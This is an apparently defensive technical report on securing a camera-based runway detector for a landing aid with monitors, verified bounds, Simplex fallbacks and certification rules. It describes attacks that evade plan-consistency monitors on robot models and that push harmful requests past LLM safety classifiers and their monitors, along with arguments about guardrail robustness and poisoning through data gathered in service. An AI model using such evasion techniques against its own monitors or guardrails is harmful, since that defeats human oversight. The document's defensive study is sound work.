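Suppose the anchor is 78, the honest prediction is 80 and τ is 20. The attacker can lower the prediction by 22 cycles, to 58. Knowing A and τ does not let him lower it further. Engineers can calculate this margin before any attack. For a single altered window, the researchers could calculate the strongest undetected attack exactly, without a search.

The absolute success rates need some caution because the paper is inconsistent about when maintenance is ordered. Under the printed rule, immediate maintenance is ordered only when the upper end of an interval of ±27.89 cycles around the prediction is below 25, which would require a negative prediction. The researchers' calculation of how fast an attacker can cause a false order uses the lower end instead. The comparison between defences is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

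The margin also covers only one step. Every accepted prediction enters the history, so an attacker can gradually lower the predictions and the anchor with them. Arunkumar and colleagues simulated an idealised attacker who makes a new plan for every window. The attacker caused false maintenance orders on 63.8% of healthy windows, and the check caught none of the attacked engines before the harm occurred. However, the attacker needed at least four windows to bring an engine's prediction down from the maximum. Resetting the anchor only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, reduced the success rate to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5% because the anchor had gone out of date.

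The slow drift of the runway rectangle, a tenth of a pixel per image, is the same kind of attack. But a landing aid has a better reference to check against, because a satellite-navigation position does not depend on what the camera saw earlier. Suppose the system raises an alarm when the two positions differ by more than 15 metres sideways, and satellite navigation stays accurate to 5 metres during the attack. Then no pattern, lamp or backdoor can make the camera's position wrong by more than 20 metres sideways without an alarm, however slowly the error grows. On a runway 45 metres wide, an aircraft 20 metres off the centreline may have some wheels beyond the edge, so the engineers need a tighter limit.

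This kind of check needs an output with physical limits, such as a rectangle that the landing aid converts into a position. It does not work for a model that only returns the probability of a failure, since every value between 0 and 1 is possible.

*ConfGuard* also gives a way to control false alarms that come in runs. The researchers first set the threshold from single windows, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate, but a version that used a history of five predictions rejected 14.0% of normal windows because one rejection left the history out of date and led to more. They then calibrated on whole engine histories, which keeps the expected rate at or below a target ρ if there are at least 1/ρ − 1 calibration engines and later engines resemble them. A 5% target requires at least 19 engines, and a 1% target at least 99. A landing aid with a target of 0.1% would need at least 999 recorded approaches.

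### Two outputs from one corrupted image

Some monitors check whether a model's outputs are consistent with its instructions or with each other. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested one such monitor on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. One of these models, DeepThinkVLA, writes a short plan before it moves the arm. The monitor scores how well the plan agrees with the instruction, and half of the score depends on whether both name the same object.

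The results are AUC scores, the same measure as the AUROC used for the runway monitors. A score of 1 is perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate attacked plans as less suspicious than normal ones.

The monitor detected an attack that swapped the object in the plan for another with an AUC of 0.996. The researchers then kept the corruption the same and varied only what it revealed to the monitor. The AUC fell to 0.493 when the attack concealed the wrong object, and to 0.259 when it also concealed the other features that the monitor scores. In live simulated runs, the monitor flagged 5.5% of attacked episodes, down from 98.9% and slightly below its false-alarm rate of 6.3%. The attack still disrupted the robot's tasks as much as it had without concealment.

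Attacks on the camera image did not need to be adapted to the detector. For small calculated changes to the pixels, the detector's AUC never exceeded 0.692. Trinh and colleagues explain that the plan and the movement depend on the same corrupted image, so they shift together. A landing aid would have this weakness if one network produced both a rectangle and the four corners of the runway, and the monitor compared only those two outputs.

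Their second experiment shows how an unfair comparison can make a monitor look useful. They combined the plan check with a Mahalanobis distance for the arm's movements. Under attack, the combination seemed to raise task success by 24.6 percentage points over the plan check alone, but the plan check's threshold was so strict that it stopped 40% to 67% of normal episodes. When they targeted a false-alarm rate of 8% for both monitors, task success was 42.2% with the combination and 48.8% with the plan check alone.

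Without a monitor, the robot completed 49.8% of episodes. The test counted every stopped episode as a failure, so no monitor could have raised that figure, and the result does not show that the monitors were useless. For a landing aid, stopping is often the right outcome, so a useful test would count the dangerous approaches that continue without a warning.

Trinh and colleagues present their result as an observed limit, not a proof that such monitors must fail. They tested one plan-writing model in simulation. In the first experiment, the attacker could also rewrite the model's internal plan, which is more access than a person with a lamp beside a runway would have.

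### Are adaptive attacks practical in real time?

Sahu and colleagues, whose AD² detector labelled every test sample correctly, accept that stronger adaptive attacks on detectors exist. But they argue that these attacks may not be feasible against real-time systems because of the computation they need and the access they assume. In their threat model, the attacker cannot query the driving program or see its parameters, but may develop an attack on a surrogate.

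This view is reasonable because a moving vehicle's cameras produce new images every fraction of a second. To get past AD², an attacker would have to alter the images from several cameras at successive moments, keep them consistent with one another, and mislead the driving program at the same time. Sound waves and electromagnetic interference probably give an attacker too little control over individual pixels for that. Trinh and colleagues also caution that their pixel attacks are diagnostic tools, and that a model's failure under them is not evidence that the same change would work in the physical world.

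The argument about computation is weaker, because an attacker can do the work beforehand. Basak and others showed in 2021 that a single change, calculated once, could mislead a model on many windows, and *ConfGuard* took its fixed attack from them. A printed pattern is also finished before the aircraft arrives. The argument about access depends on the product. It may hold for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, but the developer of the runway detector expects to sell units, which an attacker could obtain.

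Neither side has tested the attack that matters most. The precomputed change in *ConfGuard* was not adaptive, and the researchers appear to have optimised the adaptive changes separately for each window. Nobody in these studies prepared one attack in advance that misled both the model and its monitor throughout an approach. A trial could do so under the following conditions:

- One team of attackers receives a complete unit, including the monitor. Another has only public information and a surrogate. Both have a stated budget and several months.
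- The developer fixes the monitor's threshold beforehand and publishes its false-alarm rate.
- Each team hands over a finished pattern or a programmed lamp before the trial, and cannot adjust it afterwards.
- The organisers test it on approaches that the teams have not seen, with the real camera, and count those in which the position error exceeds the limit and no warning comes within two seconds.

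If the team with the surrogate succeeded, Sahu and colleagues would be wrong about this product. If only the team with the complete unit succeeded, the defence would depend on secrecy, which the threat register rules out. If both failed, their position would be stronger, but only for attackers with similar budgets. If none of 300 independent approaches succeeded, the organisers could say with 95% confidence that these particular attacks work less than 1% of the time, but they could not say this of a better attack. Until somebody runs such a trial, the claim that adaptive attacks are infeasible belongs in the register's assumptions column, along with the budget and access it assumes.

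### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every adversarial prompt, which might seem to make such trials pointless. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop a language model from answering forbidden requests, and an adversarial prompt is a text that gets past them. The paper appeared in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026.

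The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. It uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin and runs as follows:

1. A policy blocks certain prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting harmless text in front of it.
2. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
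3. Suppose a checker could confirm a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then try every blocked prompt with every possible proof until the checker confirmed one, and output that x.
4. This program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is only about 20. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits and outputs a prompt that no such short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

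Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program for it. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" blocks infinitely many prompts, so all four steps apply. Yet a filter that searches for the word enforces this policy without error, so no prompt can evade it. The policy is still a bad one, because it stops historians and lets synonyms through.

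According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), an exact guard (a filter on a model's output) for an unrestricted generator exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine in finite time whether a text breaks it.

The first theorem assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. Real models accept long but limited prompts, for which Vassilev offers a second theorem. In one case of its proof, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker can prove a false statement, but that would be just as true if the guardrail were perfect. The other case repeats the argument for growing n, but n cannot grow indefinitely when prompts are limited. A program can always store a prompt whole and print it, so no prompt needs a program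 much longer than itself.

The theorem also assumes that the guardrail works by checking proofs. Most guardrails classify prompts without proving anything, and can still be right. A cautious guardrail could also block whatever it cannot show to be acceptable. At the extreme, it would block every prompt, making it perfectly robust but useless. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it has no premise about how many acceptable prompts a guardrail may block.

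The premise that the set of rules is finite is true, since all software is finite. It remains true after every update, so if the theorem applied, it would still apply after updating.

Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive than the theorem. Human language is ambiguous, and a question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Real policies concern meaning and intent, which nobody has reduced to a precise rule. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on language-model agents nearly always succeeded, and this evidence supports his practical conclusion better than the theorem does.

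Other impossibility results state narrower premises. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads a program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the action only if it finds one. Nobody can certify this program as safe without settling Goldbach's conjecture, which is an open problem. In this result, the unprovable statement is the one that matters for safety. The result assumes that programs can carry out any computation and run without a time limit. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers only wrappers around a language model that are continuous and preserve the model's usefulness. It excludes filters with sharp cut-offs, combinations of defences and human review.

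### A component with bounded inputs

The runway detector receives images of a fixed size. An image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels has 9 million colour values of 8 bits each, so there are 2^72,000,000 possible images. The detector also carries out a fixed number of calculations on each image and then stops. A computer could therefore, in principle, try every case to find out whether any permitted change can push the rectangle out of tolerance without an alarm. Vassilev's theorem gives no reason to think that a perfect runway detector is impossible.

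In practice, no computer could try every possible image. Pérez-Acle proves a similar result for programs with a time limit, showing that every such program can be checked, but that for some of them a checker that is always right needs almost the entire time limit. Formal verification avoids trying every image, but only for small sets of changes around images that engineers already have. Checking the runway detector is therefore logically possible but takes too much computation, which better methods can reduce.

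A different limit does apply to bounded inputs. Suppose an intruder replaces the camera's images with a recording of a genuine approach to another runway. Each image is a real photograph, and the detector draws its rectangle correctly. A monitor that receives only the images must treat the recording and the original approach alike, so it must be wrong about one of them. More computing power would not help, but a satellite-navigation position would, because it contains information that the images lack.

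### Adequate against a stated attacker

Some defences would be good enough even if all of them could be defeated. In NIST's announcement of the paper, Vassilev says the aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. He recommends that defenders have their own testers constantly search for weaknesses, issue updates to fix the ones they find, and prepare to recover quickly.

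The argument about cost needs adjusting for aircraft. The operator of an online service can often change a filter within days, but a landing aid may need a new approval before its model changes, so a successful pattern could stay useful for months. The attacker can also reuse it. A pattern that costs €200,000 to develop and works on 200 aircraft costs €1,000 per aircraft. A developer should therefore compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker could gain from the whole fleet.

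According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a well-written policy specifies which errors it tolerates, at what rate, in what use and against which adversary, and who reviews the cases it gets wrong. For the runway detector, such a policy might include the claim that an attacker cannot cause a sideways error of more than 20 metres without a warning within two seconds, even if the attacker knows the model and the monitor completely and can place objects and lamps near the runway. The claim would assume that the attacker cannot interfere with satellite navigation. It does not depend on which attack comes next, and an assessor can challenge each of its conditions, although it sounds less impressive than a detection rate of 100% on a set of known attacks.

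The claim doesn't cover attackers who want to set off the alarm. Arunkumar and colleagues built an attack that made their physics check send 96.1% of decisions to a human. No wrong maintenance order went out, but the automated system had practically stopped working. Someone with a lamp could similarly force repeated go-arounds without causing a wrong position. The developer needs a separate requirement for this, such as a daily limit on forced go-arounds, after which the airport stops using the landing aid.

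## Combining prevention, detection and recovery

None of the defences described so far stops every attack in the threat register, so the developer has to combine them. The threat model determines which attacks the other defences must address. Hardening stops some of those attacks and weakens others. The runtime monitor detects some of the attacks that get through, and the fallback limits the harm once the monitor raises an alarm.

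The balance between prevention, detection and recovery depends on the threat. Hardening is the main defence against a compromised update, because an aircraft that rejects unsigned files never runs the faulty model. It does little against a strong lamp, so the monitor has to detect that the position from the camera disagrees with satellite navigation, and the pilot has to go around. If the monitor doesn't detect the attack either, nothing triggers the fallback. The developer therefore also needs a limit that applies on every approach, even without an alarm, such as a height below which the pilot must see the runway himself.

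Engineers already combine prevention, detection and recovery in conventional fault tolerance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) surveys monitors meant to keep a model's failure from becoming a catastrophe. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes placing the protection in a simpler system outside the model, which moves part of the assurance work from development to operation. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) combines a design meant to make errors less likely with error detection during operation, for a camera-based estimator of an aircraft's position on a runway.

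### Why success rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose testers try many attacks on the runway detector. Hardening lets 10% of them through, and the monitor misses 5%. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 0.5% of attacks, or one in 200, get past both. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(H) · P(M | H),

where H means that an attack gets past hardening, M means that the monitor misses it, and P(M | H) is the monitor's miss rate among attacks that have already got past hardening. The simple product is right only if that miss rate is also 5%. If the attacks that get through were chosen to escape the monitor, and it misses half of them, the result is 10% × 50% = 5%, ten times as high.

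If 100 out of 1,000 attacks get past hardening and the monitor misses 50 of the 1,000, the two rates don't determine how many attacks defeat both defences. The number is five if the monitor's misses are spread evenly over all the attacks, and 50 if they are all among the 100 that get past hardening. Both measured rates can be accurate in either case, and they only show that the number is between 0 and 50. Engineers can find it by running the monitor on the attacks that defeated the hardened model, which takes little effort once they have those attacks.

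An attacker who has bought a unit can test attacks on it until he finds one that defeats both defences, rather than picking one at random. If one attack in 200 succeeds, he should expect to need about 200 attempts. The combined rate is therefore a better measure of how long he has to search than of the risk to the next aircraft.

An attack that defeats one defence is more likely to defeat the other if the two have something in common.

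| What the defences share | How both can fail | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The network's internal values | An image that misplaces the rectangle also produces values that the monitor accepts | Check the result with geometry or another sensor |
| The camera image | A recording of another approach misleads everything calculated from it | Compare with satellite navigation |
| The training images | The detector and a backup detector learn the same backdoor | Train the backup on another supplier's images |
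| The computer | An intruder changes the rectangle and switches off the monitor | Run the monitor in isolation |
| The update key | One stolen key lets an attacker replace both the model and the monitor | Use separate keys, held by different people |

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found a failure of this kind in classifiers that sort requests to language models into safe and harmful. The attacks altered harmful requests until one classifier scored them as safe. A monitor that checked for unusual patterns in that classifier's scores missed the attacks in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack produced the same scores as a harmless request. The same kind of monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs when it checked the scores of another classifier that the attacks had not targeted. All the runs reused the same 22 requests,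 so these counts are not precise detection rates.

Adding a sensor helps only if the attacker does not control it too. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) points out that safety controllers may themselves have to rely on misleading measurements. Even with redundant sensors, software cannot work out the true state if the attacker may have corrupted at least half of them, according to *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025).

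A landing aid that uses a camera and satellite navigation can detect that the two disagree, but not which one is wrong, so it should hand over to the pilot instead of choosing. An attacker therefore needs to corrupt only one of them to force a handover. With a third independent source of position, the landing aid could outvote one corrupted source.

### Adding more monitors

Leong also tested how much extra monitors help. Each monitor compared the attacked classifier's score with that of a different classifier and raised an alarm if the gap was too large. The test used 49 altered requests that the attacked classifier had scored as safe. The best single monitor caught 46 of them, the best pair caught 48, and adding a third monitor did not catch any more.

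Detection had therefore levelled off after two monitors, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because only one attack was left for the third monitor to catch. The 95% confidence interval for the pair's detection rate also runs from 89.3% to 99.6%, and Leong picked the best pair using the same 49 requests used to measure that rate.

False alarms rose with each monitor added. Leong set each monitor to flag about 5% of clean inputs. If their false alarms are independent, two monitors together flag about 10% and three about 14%. To keep the total at 5%, Leong would have had to make each monitor less sensitive, and they might then have missed some attacks.

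The attacks in that test were not designed to evade the monitors. In a further experiment, an attacker with full access to two classifiers targeted both at once. Of 13 harmful requests that both classifiers had originally recognised, six were scored as safe by both after the attack. The two classifiers were versions of the same model from one training run, which may have made the attack easier. In the test with fixed attacks, however, Leong found no clear advantage in pairing classifiers of different designs, although four classifiers are too few to rule out an advantage.

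Some monitors failed without any attack. Leong used three language models that reason before answering to score 100 requests, and limited them to 16 tokens (short pieces of text). Their reasoning used up the limit, so none of them returned a valid score for any request. Software that reads an empty answer as a default score would not detect this failure. The landing aid should treat a missing or late result from its monitor as an alarm.

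### The timing condition

An alarm prevents harm only if enough time remains to act on it:

t_detect + t_switch + t_recover < t_harm.

The terms on the left are the time from the start of the attack to the alarm, the time until the fallback takes over, and the time the fallback needs to make the situation safe. The term on the right is the time from the start of the attack to the harm.

Each way of reducing false alarms tends to lengthen t_detect. *FIRE* (2026) describes a monitor for software experiments that checks at intervals and cancels an experiment only after several failed checks in a row. Such a monitor limits how long a fault lasts but cannot prevent an immediate failure. Monitors that look for a change in a stream of scores can also be slow. Leong's monitor needed about 40 inputs on average to raise an alarm. The runway detector would need four seconds for that many images, twice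 the limit in the threat register.

*Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) treats the detection time as random because it varies with the attack. The developer should therefore use a slow detection time in the condition rather than an average one.

For a landing, height is easier to use than time, because the aircraft sinks more slowly once it starts to pull up. In an illustrative case, the aircraft is descending at 3 metres per second. The monitor takes two seconds to warn the pilot, who takes three seconds to react. The aircraft then slows its descent steadily and stops descending after four seconds. It loses 6 metres before the warning, 9 while the pilot reacts and 6 while it pulls up, a total of 21 metres.

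The attacker decides when to switch on the lamp, so the condition has to hold even if they wait until the latest possible moment. The landing aid must therefore stop guiding the aircraft well above 21 metres, with a margin for obstacles. A monitor that waited for 50 consecutive alarms would take five seconds and raise the 21-metre figure to 30 metres.

The same error is also more urgent near the ground. The pilot has about 50 seconds to correct a sideways error of 20 metres when the aircraft is three kilometres out, but only about ten seconds at a height of 30 metres. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) recommends that monitors predict whether the whole system will violate a safety requirement, as well as checking for wrong outputs. For the landing aid, the monitor could allow less error as the aircraft descends.

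### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

A correct alarm can still be useless. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RESCUE* with vision-language-action models that controlled simulated robot arms. They saved the simulation's state every 8 or 10 steps and later restarted attempts from the saved states. The robot then either carried on or followed a scripted recovery, pausing and pulling back its arm before trying again. The researchers called a state recoverable if the robot had at least an even chance of completing the task from there.

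One model failed 66 attempts. The robot could still have succeeded in 14 of them by continuing from a saved state, and in 34 if the scripted recovery was also available. In the other 32, neither response could have led to success, whatever alarm triggered it.

When carrying on was the only option, every monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the cases that had both an alarm and a recoverable state. The monitors were not necessarily slow, because there was often little time to begin with. An alarm at a random moment would also have been too late in about 73% of recoverable failures. The scripted recovery could also make matters worse. With a deliberately weakened model, carrying on could have rescued 50 of 51 failed attempts, while the scripted recovery could have rescued only 43.

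Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it pays to stop the robot and start again. Stopping saves time if the attempt would have failed, but wastes a restart if it would have succeeded. The break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = (p / (1 − p)) · (S / C),

where p is the share of attempts that fail, S the average saving per failure, and C the cost of a false alarm. For one monitor, p was 13.7%, S was 0.079 restarts and C was 1.24 restarts, so f* was about 1.0%. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and the robot would have done better without it. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at once could have afforded a rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%.

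The tests involved no attacker, and every failure was an attempt that ran out of time. The balance is different for a landing aid, because going around can prevent a crash. In the earlier example, one alarm in 1,050 was a real attack. Going around at every alarm is worthwhile if an unanswered attack does more harm, on average, than about 1,050 go-arounds. A crash does far more harm than that, although many attacks would not cause one because the pilot would see the runway in time. The calculation also assumes that pilots still obey the alarm after hundreds of false ones.

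### GUARDIAN: control within verified bounds

One way to avoid depending on an alarm is to assume that every image may be under attack. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, built a safety filter that does this. It sits between an ordinary controller and the vehicle, and works in four steps:

1. An image arrives. If the attacker changed each pixel value by at most ε, the honest image lies within ε of the one received.
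2. A verification tool calculates bounds on every position and heading that the network could return for images in that range. The filter widens these bounds by the network's normal error, which gives a box that must contain the vehicle's true state.
3. The filter checks whether the controller's command would be safe from every state in the box, even with the worst disturbance.
4. If the command passes, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the command with the best worst case.

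"Safe" has an exact meaning here. Before operation, engineers calculate a value V(x) for each state x, as if the controller were playing a game against the disturbances. V(x) is zero or more if the controller can keep the vehicle within its limits whatever the disturbances do. A command u passes the check if

V(f(s, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every state s in the box and every disturbance d,

where f gives the next state. This extends the robustness certificate from single images prepared in advance to each image as it arrives, and from the network's output to the vehicle's movement.

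Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft that taxied at 5 metres per second and had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.021, which was enough to steer the aircraft off the runway unless the filter was running. The calculations took about 0.032 seconds of each 0.1-second step.

For about three metres of the run, the box extended beyond the edge of the runway. The filter ordered a full right turn, which moved the aircraft in a safe direction wherever it was in the box. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 other paths that fitted the images, and the aircraft stayed on the runway in all of them.

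In another test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. Where the landmarks gave poor information, the bounds widened and the filter became more cautious. An ordinary safety filter, which treated the estimated position as exact, let vehicles leave the safe area.

An attacker who stays within ε gains little from knowing how GUARDIAN works, because the filter already allows for the worst change of that size. Beyond ε, the guarantee no longer applies, and the box can be narrow and wrong without any warning. A lamp or a clearly visible pattern would exceed any small ε, so the landing aid would still need the comparison with satellite navigation.

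The guarantee also requires a single control direction that is safe from every doubtful state in the box. Near the left edge of a runway, that direction is a right turn. If the box is wide enough to reach both edges, neither turn is safe from every doubtful state in it. The filter has to check this condition during operation, and a landing aid could withdraw its guidance when the check fails.

Scaling is a further obstacle. The images in the taxiing test had 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 values, while the runway detector's images have 9 million. The computation needed for the bounds grows with the number of layers and neurons, and the computation needed for V grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the vehicle's state, which was three for the taxiing aircraft.

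### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture treats the AI component as untrustworthy from the start. It combines a high-performance controller, here a neural network, with a simpler controller that engineers trust and a monitor that switches control between them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two versions, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In both, a hypervisor divided one computer into two isolated parts. The neural network ran in one part, and the monitor and trusted controller ran in the other. Only the part with the monitor and trusted controller could operate the motors.

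One version balanced a pole on a motorised arm. Four numbers describe its state x: two angles and the speeds at which they change. The engineers calculated a region from which the trusted controller can bring the pole back upright,

xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a matrix that sets the region's shape. The monitor switches to the trusted controller when the value reaches 1, and returns control to the network only when it has fallen below 0.1. The gap keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly. In the test, a hard push brought the pole close to falling. The monitor switched, and the trusted controller recovered the balance.

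The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time. Each output was due within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 took 3.976, which leaves hardly any margin.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery before the monitor reacts, so the monitor should predict the next state instead of judging the current one. They left prediction out because computing time was short and the problem never occurred in their experiments, but an attacker would look for such a command.

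The other version was a small rover that drove along a corridor. Its monitor used LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, and defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, the rover had to stop, and a person had to approve the restart. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered the stop within the LiDAR's 100-millisecond cycle.

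Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, though they concede that this may not be a proper cyberattack. The zones limited the speed in several places, and the rover finished the course without a collision. The test shows only that the monitor can restrain a network that drives too fast.

The rover also shows how defences come to depend on each other. The monitor and the neural network read the same LiDAR distances, so an attacker who falsified them would mislead both. The monitor's side zones were small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a narrow corridor. Nesti and colleagues considered this acceptable partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. Although the rover hit nothing in this run, the monitor's settings relied on the behaviour of the component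 it was meant to control.

### Recovering without meeting the attack again

An aircraft can't stop as a rover in a corridor can, so it has to fly somewhere else to recover. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) requires that a recovery path avoid both unsafe states and states in which the attacker could strike again. After a go-around, the crew would normally try the same runway again, where the lamp may still be in place. The landing aid should therefore stay off for the next approach to that runway.

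The guidance should also stay off for the rest of the current approach. If it came back as soon as the positions agreed again, an attacker could make it appear and disappear by switching the lamp on and off.

Some recovery measures work without an alarm. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* proposes restarting the controller at fixed intervals, which ends some attacks that nobody has noticed. If the aircraft reloaded the signed model before every approach, a change to the parameters in memory would last for one approach at most, but reloading would not help against the lamp.

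### Attacks through the fallback

Attackers who only want to force go-arounds can do so by triggering the fallback. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* counts each false alarm as an additional attack, since the system loses the same performance either way. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes judging a monitor by how much safety it adds, what dangers remain and how much it reduces availability.

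Extra monitors can make it easier for an attacker to force go-arounds. Suppose the landing aid has three monitors and warns the pilot if any of them raises an alarm. An attacker who wants to cause a crash has to evade all three, but one who wants to force a go-around only has to trigger the most sensitive one. If the landing aid warned the pilot only when all three raised an alarm, an attacker could hide a dangerous attack by evading just one. If it required alarms from two of the three, an attacker would have to evade two monitors to hide a dangerous attack, or trigger two to force a go-around.

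A graded response reduces what the attacker gains. The rover slowed in two steps before it stopped. Similarly, an alarm high above the ground could switch off the camera guidance and let the pilot continue with other instruments, while an alarm near the ground would still require a go-around. An attacker who could only disturb the early part of an approach would then gain little.

An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback because the fallback is weaker. If the landing aid switched to satellite navigation whenever the camera seemed unreliable, an attacker who had already falsified the satellite signal could use a lamp to trigger the switch. Under the threat register's assumptions, nobody interferes with the camera and the satellite signal at once. If that is doubtful, the fallback must be the pilot's own view of the runway or a go-around.

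Repeated false alarms can also make a later attack easier. A crew that has gone around three times in a week because of false alarms may ignore the fourth warning. The operator should therefore investigate a cluster of false alarms at one airport as a possible attack, even if no aircraft was in danger.

### Poisoning through data from service

The developer will want to retrain the detector on images from service, especially those that set off alarms, because these images show where the detector is weak. An attacker who knows this can set off alarms to get chosen images into the training set. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) advises developers to protect updates against both accidental changes to the data and deliberate attempts to get round that protection.

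The attacker may not need much time. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 images from approaches with alarms to a training set of 12,212, making 13,212 in total. The threat register assumes that a backdoor needs at least 1% of the training images, or about 132. A camera recording 10 images a second captures that many in 13 seconds, so one staged scene beside one runway could be enough.

The developer can make this harder by limiting how many images it uses from each approach. A limit of five, for example, would force the attacker to stage the scene on at least 27 approaches. The developer should also not use the detector's own rectangles as labels, because an attack that misplaces the rectangle would then supply the wrong label as well. Staff can draw the rectangles instead, or software can calculate them from the runway's surveyed position and the aircraft's recorded position. Finally, the developer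 should check new images for backdoors in the same way as a supplier's delivery.

Recalibrating the monitor carries a similar risk. Conditions change in service, and a threshold that nobody updates may cause too many false alarms. One of Leong's monitors had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on the kind of requests used to set it up, but 23.4% on harmless requests from more varied sources. A new threshold based on a representative sample brought the rate down to 2.6%. But if the landing aid updated its threshold automatically, an attacker could start with a faint lamp and make it a little brighter each week until the monitor accepted a bright one as normal. A person should approve each new threshold after testing it on a fixed set of recorded attacks.

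### From alarms back to the threat register

Even a good monitor produces more alarms than people can investigate in detail. A fleet of 200 aircraft that each make four approaches a day flies 292,000 approaches a year. A false-warning rate of 0.1% would produce about 290 false warnings a year, and the 2.4% rate calculated earlier for a monitor that waits for 20 consecutive alarms would produce about 7,000.

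Simple rules can do much of the sorting. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a test on AI agents that process company documents. The monitors produced 10,453 findings in 220 runs, and fixed rules left about 2% for people to examine. One monitor reported the same gap in every run, which pointed to a design fault rather than a problem in a particular run. The companies were synthetic, so the 2% is little guide to the figure for a landing aid, but its developer can look for patterns in the same way.

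| Pattern of alarms | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| At the same point of every approach to one runway | A scene that the detector has not learned, such as a new solar farm | The training images or the operational design domain |
| Only when the sun is low behind the runway | Glare | The permitted hours, with a note that an attacker could exploit the same conditions |
| On one aircraft, at every airport | A turned camera, a fault or tampering | The list of assets, if it omits the part concerned |
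| On several aircraft during one evening, without a natural cause | A lamp or a pattern | The feasibility rating, and the assumption that the airport finds foreign objects within a day |

The aircraft has to store the images, the sensor positions and the monitor's scores for the whole approach, and sign them so that nobody can later alter them unnoticed. The developer can then use the recording to test whether a proposed change would have stopped the attack. Until a changed model is approved, the operator may have to restrict use of the landing aid at the affected airport.

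Attackers can also exploit the sorting rules. If the rules dismiss every alarm in low sun as glare, an attacker can use a lamp at sunset and the alarm will be dismissed. People should therefore examine a random sample of the explained alarms as well as all the unexplained ones.

The developer also can't learn from alarms about attacks that the monitor missed. Pilots' reports can reveal some of these attacks, particularly reports of wrong guidance without a warning. Each such report shows that the monitor failed, so it deserves more attention than a typical alarm. The developer can also keep recordings of approaches that seemed normal and run each improved monitor on them, which may reveal attacks that nobody noticed at the time.

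## What certification rules and standards require

Before an airline can use the landing aid, an authority must accept the developer's evidence that it is safe, even under attack. The rules on attacks come from several bodies and differ in legal force. An EU regulation binds everyone it covers. An acceptable means of compliance (AMC) is a method that EASA has agreed in advance to accept, though an applicant may propose another. Guidance material is not binding, and EASA's decision *Management of information security risks* describes it as helping to illustrate what the rules mean. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

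### Security risk assessment for aircraft

In 2020, EASA changed its certification specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft to cover safety risks from information security threats. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes how an applicant can show compliance:

1. Determine the security environment, including what the product assumes about outside organisations. For the runway detector, one assumption is that the airport finds large foreign objects within a day.
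2. Identify the assets.
3. Identify the attack paths.
4. Assess what each attack would do to safety.
5. Evaluate the level of threat, given the protection that already exists.
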